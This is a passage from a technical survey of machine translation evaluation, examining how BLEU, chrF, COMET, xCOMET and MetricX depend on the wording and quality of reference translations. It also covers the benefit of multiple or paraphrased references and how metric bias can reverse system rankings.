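A wrong source lowered COMET's score by 0.042, and a wrong reference lowered it by 0.435, about ten times as much. The reference had the larger effect in 99.5% of the examples. With a wrong reference, a good translation scored within the range of 0.33 to 0.47 that Zouhar and colleagues found for fluent but unrelated sentences, though the two studies used different test data. COMET's score then hardly reflects that the translation still fits its source.

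xCOMET responded strongly to both swaps, but the wrong reference still cost it one and a half times as much. MetricX depended on the direction. Into English, the wrong reference did 1.7 times as much damage, while out of English the two swaps did the same damage on average. MetricX may lean on whichever text is in English, but as Gain and colleagues acknowledge, testing that would take language pairs without English.

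The swap is strong evidence that the reference dominates in COMET, but weaker evidence about valid alternatives. An unrelated reference differs from the candidate in both meaning and wording. When a candidate paraphrases its reference, their vectors are close together, and the swap doesn't show how COMET treats such small distances. Milder damage to the reference has milder effects. Kim and colleagues introduced specific errors into references and found xCOMET and MetricX more robust than older metrics, except to wrong names, which none detected.

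### A correct rewording against a wrong near-copy

Candidate B, with "delayed" for "cancelled", scores higher than candidate A under BLEU because it matches the reference except for that one word. The 2022 paper by Rei and colleagues includes a test built on the same contrast. Each item pairs a second correct translation, worded differently, with a reference in which a detail such as a number or a name has been altered. The metric passes if it scores the correct translation higher.

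BLEU almost never scored the correct rewording above the copied sentence with an error. The combined COMET-22 did so every time when the error reversed the meaning, in more than 86% of cases when it was a wrong name, and in more than 65% when it was a wrong number. The direct-assessment model did worst of the combined models. The reference-free version was more robust than the combined metric, and Rei and colleagues concluded that, given a reference, the models rely on word overlap and can miss small but critical errors. Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to measuring how much a reference harms the scores of valid alternatives.

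Karpinska and colleagues built DEMETR by adding single errors to translations. COMET's score fell in 94.8% of cases and BERTScore's in 98.1%, much more often than BLEU's. But the drops didn't always match how serious the error was. They measured each drop as a share of the drop for an empty translation. Across the learned metrics, a wrong number lowered the score by between 0.4% and 7% of that amount, while repeating the last word four times, which is unlikely to mislead a reader, lowered it by between 9% and 72%. A correct but unusual wording could easily lower the score more than a wrong number does, but DEMETR has no correct rewordings, so it can't show whether this happens.

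Later work tried to make COMET more sensitive to such errors. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, aligned each candidate with its reference using the fewest edits that turn one into the other. They tagged each word piece OK or BAD, depending on whether it needed an edit, and fed the tags to COMET along with the texts. Accuracy on DEMETR rose from 93.7% to 96.2%, and average agreement with human judgements rose slightly, from a tau of 0.321 to 0.334. But a harmless synonym such as "informed" gets the same BAD tag as an error such as "delayed". The network may learn to ignore the tag on the synonym, but neither figure measures how much the tags lower the scores of correct rewordings.

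### Constructions that metrics misjudge

A test suite for WMT's 2024 metrics task gives more detailed evidence because each source sentence tests one point of grammar or vocabulary. In *Machine Translation Metrics are better in evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs*, Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues (2024) collected translations of these sentences from about a hundred systems and had them labelled correct or incorrect, partly by rules and partly by linguists. Each test pairs a correct translation with an incorrect one and uses another correct translation as the reference. The metric should score the correct candidate higher, and guessing would get half the pairs right.

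Over all categories for English–German, COMET-22 got 79.9% right, BERTScore 71.9%, chrF 70.8% and BLEU 66.5%. Some of the individual constructions differ a good deal from these averages:

| Construction (English–German) | COMET-22 | xCOMET | MetricX-24 | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 95 | 91 | 93 | 85 | 81 |
| Passive voice | 78 | 77 | 84 | 52 | 44 |
| Units of measurement | 59 | 58 | 61 | 61 | 58 |
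| Simple future, verb with two objects | 45 | 78 | 70 | 59 | 58 |
| Several connectors in one sentence | 36 | 44 | 44 | 72 | 68 |

The learned metrics do best where correct translations vary most. An English idiom can have several German equivalents that share no words, and COMET-22 still scored the correct translation higher than an incorrect one 95% of the time. Translations of the passive also vary, since a German translator can keep it, use an active verb with *man* ("one"), or recast the sentence. BLEU did worse than guessing on passives.

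However, success with the passive does not prove that a metric recognises two constructions as equivalent. One entry, sentinel-cand-mqm, scores the candidate without using the source or the reference, and it also got 78% of the passive pairs right. This may be because many of the wrong translations were clumsy German.

For units of measurement, no metric in the table did much better than guessing at which translation was correct, so these metrics are unlikely to give a good score to "just under 5 kilometres" as a translation of "3 miles". The 45% for the simple future is odder, since xCOMET got 78% on the same sentences, which typically follow the pattern "will give somebody something". Avramidis and colleagues list this construction among the hardest but don't explain why. The last row is based on only 25 test items, so its percentages could change a lot with a few more.

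Metrics were more accurate on translations from newer systems. xCOMET was right 79.1% of the time when both translations in a pair came from large language models, and 69.7% of the time when both came from older translation networks.

### What happens to COMET when only the wording changes

Yazdani and colleagues found that paraphrasing the output of sign-language translation systems cut BLEU scores by more than half. Zouhar and colleagues ran similar experiments with COMET, on both the translations and the references.

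In one experiment, researchers kept the systems' translations the same and replaced WMT's English–German references with versions that Freitag and colleagues had asked people to paraphrase as much as possible. The COMET score of the best of 22 systems from 2019 fell from 0.869 to 0.818, and all but one of the others lost between 0.05 and 0.06. Since the translations hadn't changed, the drop shows that a COMET score depends on how the reference is worded, as long as the paraphrases kept the meaning. The ranking hardly moved (tau = 0.98) because nearly every system lost about the same amount. That fits a field of similar systems, but it doesn't show what would happen if one of them translated much more freely than the rest.

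In the other experiment, the reference stayed the same and GPT-4o paraphrased the output of ten leading systems. The average COMET score fell from 0.853 to 0.838, a much smaller percentage drop than BLEU's in the sign-language study. The drop still isn't negligible, because COMET scores fall in a narrow range and the best and worst of the ten systems were only 0.031 apart before paraphrasing.

That loss may not come only from moving away from the reference, because a paraphrase can also be a worse translation. GPT-4o paraphrased without the source, and Zouhar and colleagues did not check whether it had dropped or altered anything. The score from a version of COMET that uses no reference fell much less, from 0.825 to 0.822, which suggests that most of the loss came from the reference. This is weak evidence, because the reference-free version has weaknesses of its own and the two scales may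 differ. Both scores fell most for the same three top systems, as they would if paraphrasing had reduced a real advantage in those systems' translations.

### Judging without the source

BERTScore and the reference-only version of MetricX judge a translation using only the reference. Gain and colleagues call this "source-free" evaluation and argue that it can't establish whether a translation is faithful. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. A reference may have to specify one of them. If it specifies Mohan, a candidate that keeps the ambiguity looks like a mistranslation, while one that also specifies Mohan, without support from the source, looks perfect.

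A source-free metric can also mistake a complete translation for an incomplete one when the reference translator adds information. Suppose the reference for "Mir wurde gesagt" is "The railway staff told me", because the translator knew the context. The metric would then treat "I was told" as omitting the railway staff, even though they aren't in the German sentence.

Metrics that use the reference but not the source do well in ordinary tests, which is the best argument against worrying about reliance on the reference. On the English–German test suite, the reference-only MetricX-24 was right 80.7% of the time and the hybrid version 81.0%. For English–Russian, the reference-only version was right 82.5% of the time and the hybrid 80.5%. One model in the 2022 study by Rei and colleagues had a tau of 0.322 both with the reference alone and with the source added. References also supply knowledge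 that a metric lacks. With place names in the English–German suite, the reference-only MetricX-24 was right 92% of the time and the source-only version 32%.

The two sides are measuring different things. In most test items the reference has the same meaning as the source, so comparing a translation with the reference is enough to tell a valid alternative from an error. For example, a metric can accept "They told me the train was cancelled" and reject "delayed" without the German source. When the reference adds or omits information, or picks one of two possible readings, a metric that doesn't use the source can't tell a valid alternative from an error, however good it is at recognising paraphrases. Such cases may be too rare to change an average score, so Gain and colleagues want developers to report them separately. They cite a study of 47 metrics in which reference-based ones often failed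 when only the source could settle which translation was better.

Having the source as an input is not enough either, as COMET's loss of 0.042 for a wrong one shows.

### A comparison that would isolate the reference

To show that a metric is biased towards the reference, an experiment has to hold quality constant and vary only the resemblance. Two references and two candidates are enough. Let *r₁* and *r₂* be equally good translations of one source that differ in construction. Candidate *h₁* is built like *r₁* and *h₂* like *r₂*. If S(*h*, *r*) is the score of a candidate against a reference, the average bonus for resemblance is

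$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,S(h_1,r_1) + S(h_2,r_2) - S(h_1,r_2) - S(h_2,r_1)\,]$$

Each candidate appears in B once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each reference. If the effects of candidate and reference are additive, anything a metric adds or deducts for a candidate's length or fluency cancels out, as does any difference that arises because one reference yields lower scores than the other. A metric that responded only to quality would have a B of zero.

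The train sentence gives an example of the calculation for BLEU. The references are "I was told that the train had been cancelled" and "They told me the train was cancelled", and the candidates are the same sentences with "told" replaced by "informed". The candidates score 66.1 and 64.3 against the reference with the same construction, but 11.3 and 11.7 against the other. B is nearly 54 points on BLEU's 100-point scale, although a passenger would act on both sentences in the same way. None of the studies above ran this comparison for COMET, xCOMET or MetricX.

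It is hard to make sure that the candidates are equally good. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of whether metrics penalize longer translations, shows how to do it. Two professional bilingual annotators per language pair saw the source and both candidates and judged accuracy and fluency. The study kept a pair of candidates only if both annotators independently rated them as equal, and 1,759 of 1,851 pairs passed. For a test of reference bias, the annotators should not see either reference, since it could sway them as it might sway the metric.

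The experiment also needs a comparison, because 0.02 on COMET's scale means little by itself. A third candidate could provide one by copying *r₁* except for one serious error, as candidate B does. If the score drops less for "delayed" than for switching to the construction of *r₂*, the metric will rank the wrong near-copy above the correct alternative.

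## What one reference records, and what more references add

A test set with one reference per segment contains only one of the valid translations of each sentence. How much that choice affects a score depends on how varied the valid translations are and on how typical, or even how correct, the reference is.

### How many valid translations there are

Even the train sentence has many valid translations. An English version can open with "I was told", "I was informed", "I've been told", "They told me" or "Someone told me". It can include or omit "that", continue with "the train had been", "the train has been" or "the train was", and end with "cancelled", "canceled" or "called off". That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 sentences, nearly all of them acceptable. Moving clauses or turning verbs into nouns would add more.

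Dreyer and Marcu (2012) estimated how many valid translations real test sentences have, using 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. In *HyTER*, annotators built translations up from small phrases. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano", an annotator first types the English equivalents of "primer ministro" ("prime minister", "PM", "premier", "head of government") and stores them on a card. The annotator then combines smaller cards into a larger one in every order that works, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". The card for the whole sentence is a network in which each path from start to end is one translation.

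The median network built by one annotator had 1.5 million paths for an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million for a Chinese one. When Dreyer and Marcu merged all the annotators' networks, so that a path could switch from one person's phrasing to another's partway through, the medians rose to 210 billion and 850 billion. Some of these paths are bad English. Of the 1,836 paths closest to actual human and machine translations, 90% were judged grammatical by at least one of three English speakers. This test was lenient and covered only grammar, so the counts are best read as orders of magnitude.

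Even these networks were missing most of the independent professional translations that Dreyer and Marcu compared with them. They had to edit an average of 19% of the words in a translation from Arabic, and 34% in one from Chinese, to turn it into the nearest path in the network. About half of the edits were trivial, such as adding or removing an optional "the" or swapping "this" and "that".

A new metric, also called HyTER, uses these networks. It counts the fewest word edits that turn a candidate into any path in the network, and divides by the length of that path. With the 90-sentence network above, "They told me the train was cancelled" (candidate A) needs no edits and scores a perfect 0. "I was told that the train had been delayed" (candidate B) needs one edit in nine words and scores 0.11, so the wrong translation now ranks below the right one.

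HyTER ranked five Chinese–English systems in the same order as human judges did, while BLEU and two similar metrics did not. Its advantage was less clear on single sentences, where Dreyer and Marcu compared each metric's scores with the number of edits a person needed to correct the translation. For Chinese, HyTER correlated with the edit counts at about 0.7 and BLEU with four references at 0.61, but for Arabic BLEU was slightly ahead, at 0.68 against 0.64.

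Such networks have remained rare because they take so long to build. Two or three annotators spent a combined 4 to 7.5 hours on each sentence, so a test set of a thousand sentences would take two to four years of full-time work.

Their data also show that BLEU scores can fall well below 100 even when translations contain no serious mistakes. Scored against one other human translation, the professional translations averaged a BLEU of 40 from Arabic and 28 from Chinese. With three references, the averages rose to 59 and 46.

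### A translator's habits in the score

Translators share habits, so the quirks of single references don't all average out over a large test set, as random ones would. Translations often keep traces of the source language in their word order and vocabulary, which researchers call *translationese*. Machine translations usually keep similar traces, so they overlap with the references more than two equally good but freer translations would overlap with each other.

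For the German references in WMT's 2019 English–German test set, Freitag and colleagues aligned each German word with its English counterpart and calculated the average distance between their positions. It was 5.2 positions in the official reference and 5.3 in a new professional translation. In versions that linguists had paraphrased as freely as possible, it was 6.4 and 6.9.

Much of the overlap between a leading system and the official reference came from stock phrases. The most common four-token match was the German for ", he said.", which matched 28 times. A translation gets those matches by keeping the speaker after the quotation, as in the English. Against a paraphrased reference, the most common matches were specific content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for a 7.5-magnitude earthquake.

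Working conditions also encourage literal translation. WMT's translators kept one target sentence for each source sentence, so they could not split or merge sentences. Some references start as machine output that a person corrects (*post-editing*), and these retain the system's wording.

Suppose a system translates the German as "They told me the train was delayed", and a post-editor creates the reference by changing only the last word, giving "They told me the train was cancelled". The system's wrong translation scores 80.9 on BLEU against this reference, while another system's correct translation, "I was told that the train had been cancelled", scores 12.0.

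Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used four sets of Czech references for English news from WMT's 2020 campaign. One set consisted largely of post-edited output from a competing system. Post-edited references allow a fair comparison only if someone corrects each system's output separately, because every mismatch then marks something the editor thought needed changing. That requires new human work for every system, which automatic metrics are meant to avoid.

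### Paraphrasing the reference on purpose

If literal references favour literal systems, a freer reference might correct the bias. Freitag and colleagues tested this on the 22 English–German systems from 2019. They commissioned a second professional translation and had linguists paraphrase both references. In a pilot, the linguists changed too little to matter, so the final instructions were to change as much as possible without altering the meaning. Raters scored from 0 to 100 how well each version conveyed the English.

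| Reference | Human rating | BLEU's agreement with human ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second professional translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the official reference | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated translation for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Both translations together, as two BLEU references | – | 0.75 |
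| All four together | – | 0.75 |

The reference that people rated second lowest gave the best ranking of systems. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU ordered about eight more pairs the way human judges did. On WMT's 2018 systems, the gain was larger, from 0.75 to 0.91.

The improvement was mostly among the best systems. Human judges ranked Facebook's system first, but its BLEU score ranked sixth among the seven best systems with the official reference and first with the paraphrased one. The paraphrased reference also lowered BLEU scores from the forties to about 15, because so few runs of words still matched.

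Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own. The first learned only from human translations, the second also trained on German text machine-translated back into English, and the third passed its output through a model that rewrites it into more natural German. Human raters scored the first system 84.5, the second 87.8 and the third 86.1. With the official reference, BLEU ranked the first system highest, at 39.4, ahead of the others at 37.9 and 34.6. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU matched the human ranking, but the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, and such small differences are weak evidence for a ranking.

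Adding the paraphrases to the ordinary references didn't help, as the last row of the table shows. The few runs that matched a paraphrase mostly matched an ordinary reference too, so the total hardly changed.

Later work has narrowed the finding. When Zouhar and colleagues used the same paraphrased references with COMET, the ranking of the 2019 systems barely changed. In the Czech data, translation scholars wrote one set of references, avoiding translationese and often restructuring sentences so that new information came last, as is natural in Czech. These were the best translations by human standards, but the automatic scores agreed slightly better with human judgements when the reference came from a good commercial agency. Freer references helped BLEU rank whole systems in one language pair, but they are less useful for scoring single sentences when most candidates are still literal.

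A language model may now vary its wording more than the translator whose reference it is compared with. *Towards Multiple References Era* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted the distinct tokens in several translations of one Chinese–English test set. The human reference had 7,244 and GPT-3.5's translation had 8,222, more than any conventional system's translation in the study.

### When the reference is wrong

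A reference is only one of many possible translations, and it may also contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues collected the errors that annotators marked under the MQM scheme in WMT's references and system outputs from 2022 to 2024. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. It came second among 15 entries for Japanese–Chinese and eighth among 15 for English–Spanish. English–German had two references, which came sixth and ninth among 19.

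Between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair and year. In 2024 the range was 19% to 48%. The highest shares reflect the annotators as much as the translators, since those language pairs also had the most errors marked in the machine translations. Many of the errors are also minor matters of style.

To find out what a faulty reference does to a score, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REBEAL, from 705 English segments with post-edited references in German, Chinese and Korean. They damaged the references in seven ways and left the candidates alone. For each metric they report the *violation rate*:

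$$\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\,M(h_i, r_i) < M(h_i, \tilde r_i)\,]$$

*h* is the candidate, *r* the clean reference and *r̃* the damaged one. M is the metric's score, with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. The bracket is 1 when the candidate scores higher against the damaged reference and 0 otherwise, so a good metric has a rate near zero. In the table, the clean reference is "I was told that the train to Cologne had been cancelled", and the rates are averages over the three languages.

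| Damage | Example | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | I was tlod that the tarin to Cologne had been cancelled | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated source text | Mir wurde gesagt that the train to Cologne had been cancelled | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong language | Me dijeron que habían cancelado el tren a Colonia | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | The next one left two hours later | 0% | 4% | 4% |
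| Neighbouring sentence added | I was told that the train to Cologne had been cancelled. The next one left two hours later | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | I was told that the train to Cologne had not been cancelled | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped | I was told that the train to Hamburg had been cancelled | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Kim and colleagues treat the wrong-language result as a flaw in the learned metrics. That is debatable, because the Spanish sentence in the table has the right content, and a metric built on a multilingual model can use that content in its score.

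They stress the failure on names most and call it a blind spot that all the metrics share. But names alone can't explain why chrF rose by 43 points on average. A correct candidate contains "Cologne", so changing the reference to "Hamburg" removes matching characters and should lower the score.

The score had fallen by 40 points for references in the wrong language, so the candidates must have scored at least about 40 against the clean references and over 80 against the ones with swapped names. Scores that high mean that the swapped references were nearly identical to the candidates. The increase was largest, at 49 points, where the fewest names had been changed. GPT-5.5 made the swaps, and it may have rewritten the sentences as well or started from a text resembling the machine translations.

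If so, the test compares a correct reference in different words with a near-copy of the candidate that has a wrong name, and so measures how far similar wording can hide a factual error. In about a quarter of segments, xCOMET and MetricX scored the candidate higher against the near-copy than against the correct reference. When the fewest names were changed, the share was 38% for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX. Real references resemble the case with the fewest changes, because 87% of reference segments with a marked name error had only one such error.

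Karpinska and colleagues, who introduced errors into the candidate instead of the reference, also found signs of a weakness with names. A reference-free version of COMET reacted more strongly to a misspelled word than to a replaced name.

Kim and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors in the two English–German references from 2024. They treated one reference as the candidate translation and scored it against the other, keeping only the 288 segments in which annotators had found no errors in the candidate. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the other reference was also error-free and 52.2 where it contained errors. Some of that drop may reflect harder sentences, because the candidate's score on a metric that uses no reference also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895.

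### BLEU with more than one reference

BLEU's formula changes in two places when there are several references. The limit for clipping is now the highest count of a run in any single reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{h}\sum_{g \in h} \min\big(\text{count}_h(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{r_j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{h}\sum_{g \in h} \text{count}_h(g)}$$

The sums are over every candidate *h* and every distinct n-word sequence *g* in it. The brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the candidate's, or the shorter one if two are equally close.

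Now add candidate A, "They told me the train was cancelled", as a second reference for the train sentence.

| Candidate | One reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Someone told me the train was cancelled | 12.4 | 80.9 |
| They told me the train was delayed (wrong) | 11.7 | 80.9 |
| I was told me the train was cancelled (ungrammatical) | 23.9 | 81.3 |
| I was told that the train had been delayed (B, wrong) | 86.3 | 86.3 |
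| I was informed that the train had been cancelled | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| I was told of the train's cancellation | 19.7 | 26.3 |

"Someone told me the train was cancelled" gains 68 points because six of its seven words match the new reference in an unbroken sequence. It still scores below candidate B, whose score doesn't fall when a reference is added because its matches with the original reference still count.

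The second reference also raises "They told me the train was delayed" to the same score as the correct sentence. Each added reference raises the BLEU scores of valid alternatives and those of sentences that match it except for one wrong word.

The ungrammatical sentence scores slightly higher still, because it begins like one reference and ends like the other, and the program pools the runs from both without tracking which reference they came from. Qin and Specia (2015) object to this pooling in *Truly Exploring Multiple References for Machine Translation Evaluation* because it ignores how often a run recurs across the references. They propose weighting the runs in BLEU accordingly. In the train example, "the train" occurs in both references and "had been" in only one, so "the train" is more likely to be a necessary phrase.

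The two rewordings at the bottom of the table show how little one extra reference covers. "Informed" is in neither reference, so the score for the rewording that uses it doesn't change. "I was told of the train's cancellation" also matches nothing new, and its score rises only because the second reference has the same number of words, which removes the brevity penalty.

chrF++ and COMET don't pool references. SacreBLEU's chrF++ compares the candidate with each reference separately and keeps the best score. COMET accepts one reference at a time, so users run it once per reference and take the average or maximum score. This prevents a mixture of two references from scoring well, but a wrong translation that nearly copies either one still scores well.

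### What the extra references gained in practice

Human references are expensive, so researchers have tried to generate more references from the one they have. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained models to paraphrase the English references for WMT's 2019 systems. Five paraphrases from the most varied method raised the average BLEU score from 29.8 to 40.1, and twenty raised it to 47.3.

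Agreement with human judges improved much less. The five paraphrases raised BLEU's correlation with human scores for whole systems by 0.024 on average, while the best metric in that year's competition had a correlation 0.079 higher than plain BLEU's. Using twenty paraphrases instead of five brought no additional improvement.

Bawden and colleagues explain why by counting BLEU's decisions on pairs of translations of the same sentence. The extra references corrected up to 9.6% of these decisions but turned almost as many from right to wrong. Two native speakers also wrote five paraphrases for each of 500 references, making them as different as they could. These corrected 8.3% of the decisions and turned 6.5% from right to wrong. The paraphrases were good, so the limit comes mostly from how BLEU uses references, as in the train example, where the scores of the correct and the wrong sentence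 rose together.

Zeng and colleagues report larger gains with references from a language model. GPT-3.5 wrote 40 translations of each segment in three language pairs from WMT's 2022 campaign, and an optional filter removed those too similar to the rest. The table gives results without the filter, measured as how often a metric ranked two systems in the same order as the human judges did.

| Metric | One human reference | 40 generated references |
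|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| chrF | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| COMET (2020 version) | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| BLEURT, another learned metric | 84.7% | 86.4% |

BLEU gained the most, as expected of the metric most affected by different wording. With 40 references, it was still seven points behind COMET with one reference. A variant of BLEU that matches parts of words rose from 74.1% to 81.3% when Zeng and colleagues also used the filter.

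*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2024), which likewise used language models to reword references, also reports better agreement with human judges.

Extra references also reduce the advantage a system gains from memorising a test set. A language model may have memorised a public test set's reference during training, which lets it score well by reproducing it. To simulate this, Zeng and colleagues trained a Japanese–Chinese system on the test set. Its part-word BLEU score rose by 8.8 points with the original reference but by only 0.3 with several references. The advantage on BLEURT shrank less, from 2.5 points to 1.3. A memorised sentence matches one reference very closely, but this gives a smaller advantage when other systems' wording can match other references.

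### Better references or more of them

The gains above depended on who or what wrote the references. Zeng and colleagues tested two machine-made references per segment for Chinese–English, measuring how well part-word BLEU correlated with human scores for whole systems. The correlation was 0.73 with the human reference alone, 0.54 with two translations from commercial systems, and 0.69 with two from GPT-3.5. It rose to 0.79 when the GPT-3.5 prompt included the human reference as an example. Machine references probably favour systems that translate in the same way, and adding a second, similar reference reinforces the bias.

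For single segments, however, scores based on either kind of machine reference correlated better with human judgements than scores based on the human reference, with a tau of at least 0.18 against 0.14. Having two wordings to match seems to matter more here than who wrote them.

Zouhar and Bojar compared human references of different quality. They measured how well metrics agreed with human judgements on single segments, again using tau.

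| Czech references | BLEU | COMET-22 | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agency, largely post-edited machine output | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| Another standard agency | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| All four, scores averaged | 0.134 | 0.199 | 0.166 |

Switching from the worst reference to the best single one helped BLEU about as much as then using all four. Neither change made much difference to COMET-22. Averaging scores over the references worked about as well here as taking the highest, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that only taking the highest helped the learned metrics. They had 40 generated references per segment, and an average over that many includes a lot of poor or irrelevant comparisons.

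One headline in the Czech data shows how much the choice of reference can matter. The English is "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", and one system's translation follows it closely. That translation's BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100 depending on which of 13 good references Zouhar and Bojar used. It scored lowest against the best human translation, which begins with Europe's elite and puts the students last. Its score from the 2020 version of COMET also varied, from 0.78 to 1.31, on a scale with no fixed limits.

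A cheaper way to improve a reference is to have someone revise it. Even lay bilinguals' edits to the human references raised the metrics' agreement with human judgements by 0.011 to 0.019. Professionals' edits raised agreement by 0.025 for the worst set and by almost nothing for the scholars' set. The revised references gave lower BLEU scores than the originals, so a reference that produces high scores is not necessarily a good one for evaluation.

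Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from the whole pool and found that most of the benefit came from the first seven. An earlier study they cite, from before neural translation, found that a test set of 3,000 sentences with one reference each was about as reliable as one of 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each.

They also worked out how to spend a limited budget, assuming that a good agency charges twice as much as a standard one and the scholars three times as much. If the budget was two or three times the price of the cheapest complete set, it was better to buy higher-quality references for part of the test set than a second reference for all of it. Several references per segment were worthwhile only with a larger budget. Mixing cheap and expensive references within a test set did no harm, so it was worth having even a quarter of the segments translated well. These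 results come from one small test set in one language direction, and the prices are assumptions.

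## When lost points change which system looks better

Papers mostly use metrics to compare systems, so the figure that counts is usually the average over a test set. If every system loses the same number of points for valid alternatives, all the scores are too low but the comparison still comes out right. It can come out wrong when three things are true together:

1. The metric deducts points for valid alternatives.
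2. The systems differ in how often they produce them.
3. The system that produces more of them doesn't win the points back elsewhere.

The better system will then rank below a worse one if its extra deductions exceed the points it gains by making fewer mistakes.

BLEU and chrF++ clearly satisfy the first condition, and COMET probably does too, though it deducts much less. There is less evidence for the second, because hardly anyone counts valid alternatives for each system. But Zeng and colleagues found a wider vocabulary in GPT-3.5's translation of a test set than in any conventional system's, and the rule-based Systran was much better than its BLEU scores suggested. The third condition can fail if the reference is a free translation, since another free translation may then match it more often than a literal one does. This is probably uncommon, because most references stay fairly close to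 the source.

### A toy case

Suppose a metric deducts 30 points when a translation departs from the reference in a valid way and 15 points when it contains an error. These numbers are close to what BLEU did with the train sentence, where the correct "informed" cost 34 points and the wrong "delayed" cost 14. Now compare two systems:

| System | Segments with a valid departure | Segments with an error | Average loss |
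|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 10% | 0.20 × 30 + 0.10 × 15 = 7.5 |
| Y | 50% | 2% | 0.50 × 30 + 0.02 × 15 = 15.3 |

Y makes a fifth as many errors as X, but its average score is 7.8 points lower. If both systems departed from the reference in 30% of segments, X would lose 10.5 points and Y 9.3, so Y would correctly score higher.

It takes surprisingly little to reverse the order. Y's lower error rate is worth only 1.2 points (8% of segments at 15 points each). Since a departure costs 30, Y falls behind as soon as it departs in more than 24% of segments, against X's 20%. In general, if a departure costs *d* points and an error costs *e*, the metric ranks the better system Y below X when

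$$d\,(a_Y - a_X) > e\,(b_X - b_Y)$$

where *a* is a system's rate of valid departures and *b* its error rate.

A metric therefore doesn't have to ignore wording completely. With the rates in the table, it ranks X and Y correctly as long as it deducts less than 4 points per departure. A metric that deducted 3 would take 2.1 points from X and 1.8 from Y.

Real deductions vary, and BLEU's don't simply add up, but something similar happened with the three systems that Freitag and colleagues built. BLEU with the official reference ranked the first one highest, but human raters preferred both of the others.

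### More segments, the same bias

Papineni and colleagues expected losses on single sentences to cancel out over a test set. Random losses do cancel out over a thousand segments, because X happens to match the reference in some and Y in others. But Y's extra losses in the toy case come from how it translates, so they recur in every large sample. With ten segments, Y would still come out ahead by chance about one time in ten, but with a thousand it almost never would, so a longer test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

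Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, make this point statistically. A metric-only comparison averages the score differences between two systems over M segments. The variance of that average is the variance of a single difference divided by M, so it is tiny for a large test set. However, the average is still a biased estimate because the metric itself is biased.

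Using WMT's 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues calculated two thresholds for the score difference between two systems, and these can differ widely. The first is the difference needed for 80% confidence that it is statistically significant on the metric itself. The second is the difference needed for 80% confidence that human ratings also differ significantly, in the same direction.

| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant for human raters |
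|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |

A BLEU difference of 2 points would usually pass a significance test, but it is too small to be confident that people would notice an improvement. Human ratings are also noisy, which explains part of this mismatch. Lavie and colleagues add that their thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

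Gao and colleagues propose using a small number of human ratings to remove the bias. Let Δm be the difference between X's and Y's metric scores on a segment and Δh the difference between their human ratings. People rate L segments, and U segments have only metric scores. The estimated difference in quality is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} \Delta m \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \left(\Delta h - \lambda\,\Delta m\right)$$

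The weight λ can be anything without biasing the result, and Gao and colleagues choose the value that makes it most precise.

This example uses the toy case with λ = 1 and assumes that human raters deduct 15 points for an error and nothing for a valid departure. On the unrated segments, the metric scores X 7.8 points higher than Y on average. On the rated segments, the raters score Y 1.2 points higher, so the correction is −1.2 − 7.8 = −9. Adding this to 7.8 gives −1.2, the true difference.

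The amount of human work the metric saves depends on the correlation between Δm and Δh. If most segments have only metric scores, the share of ratings saved is about the square of that correlation. In the toy case, assuming that errors and departures occur independently, that share is about 6%. If a departure lost 3 points instead of 30, it would be 87%. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and propose using the average to choose between metrics.

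### How researchers test a metric against people

*Meta-evaluation* tests how well a metric's scores agree with human judgements. At system level, researchers check whether the metric and the judges rank whole systems alike. At segment level, they check whether the two agree about different translations of the same passage. A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other. Random mistakes on single passages hurt it at segment level but mostly average out at system level. A small, steady bonus for one system hardly shows in single passages but can decide the overall ranking.

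The simplest system-level measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs in which the metric and the judges prefer the same system. WMT used it from 2021 to 2023. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, object that it counts a clear win and a near-tie equally. It also produces few distinct values. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics received only 11 different scores.

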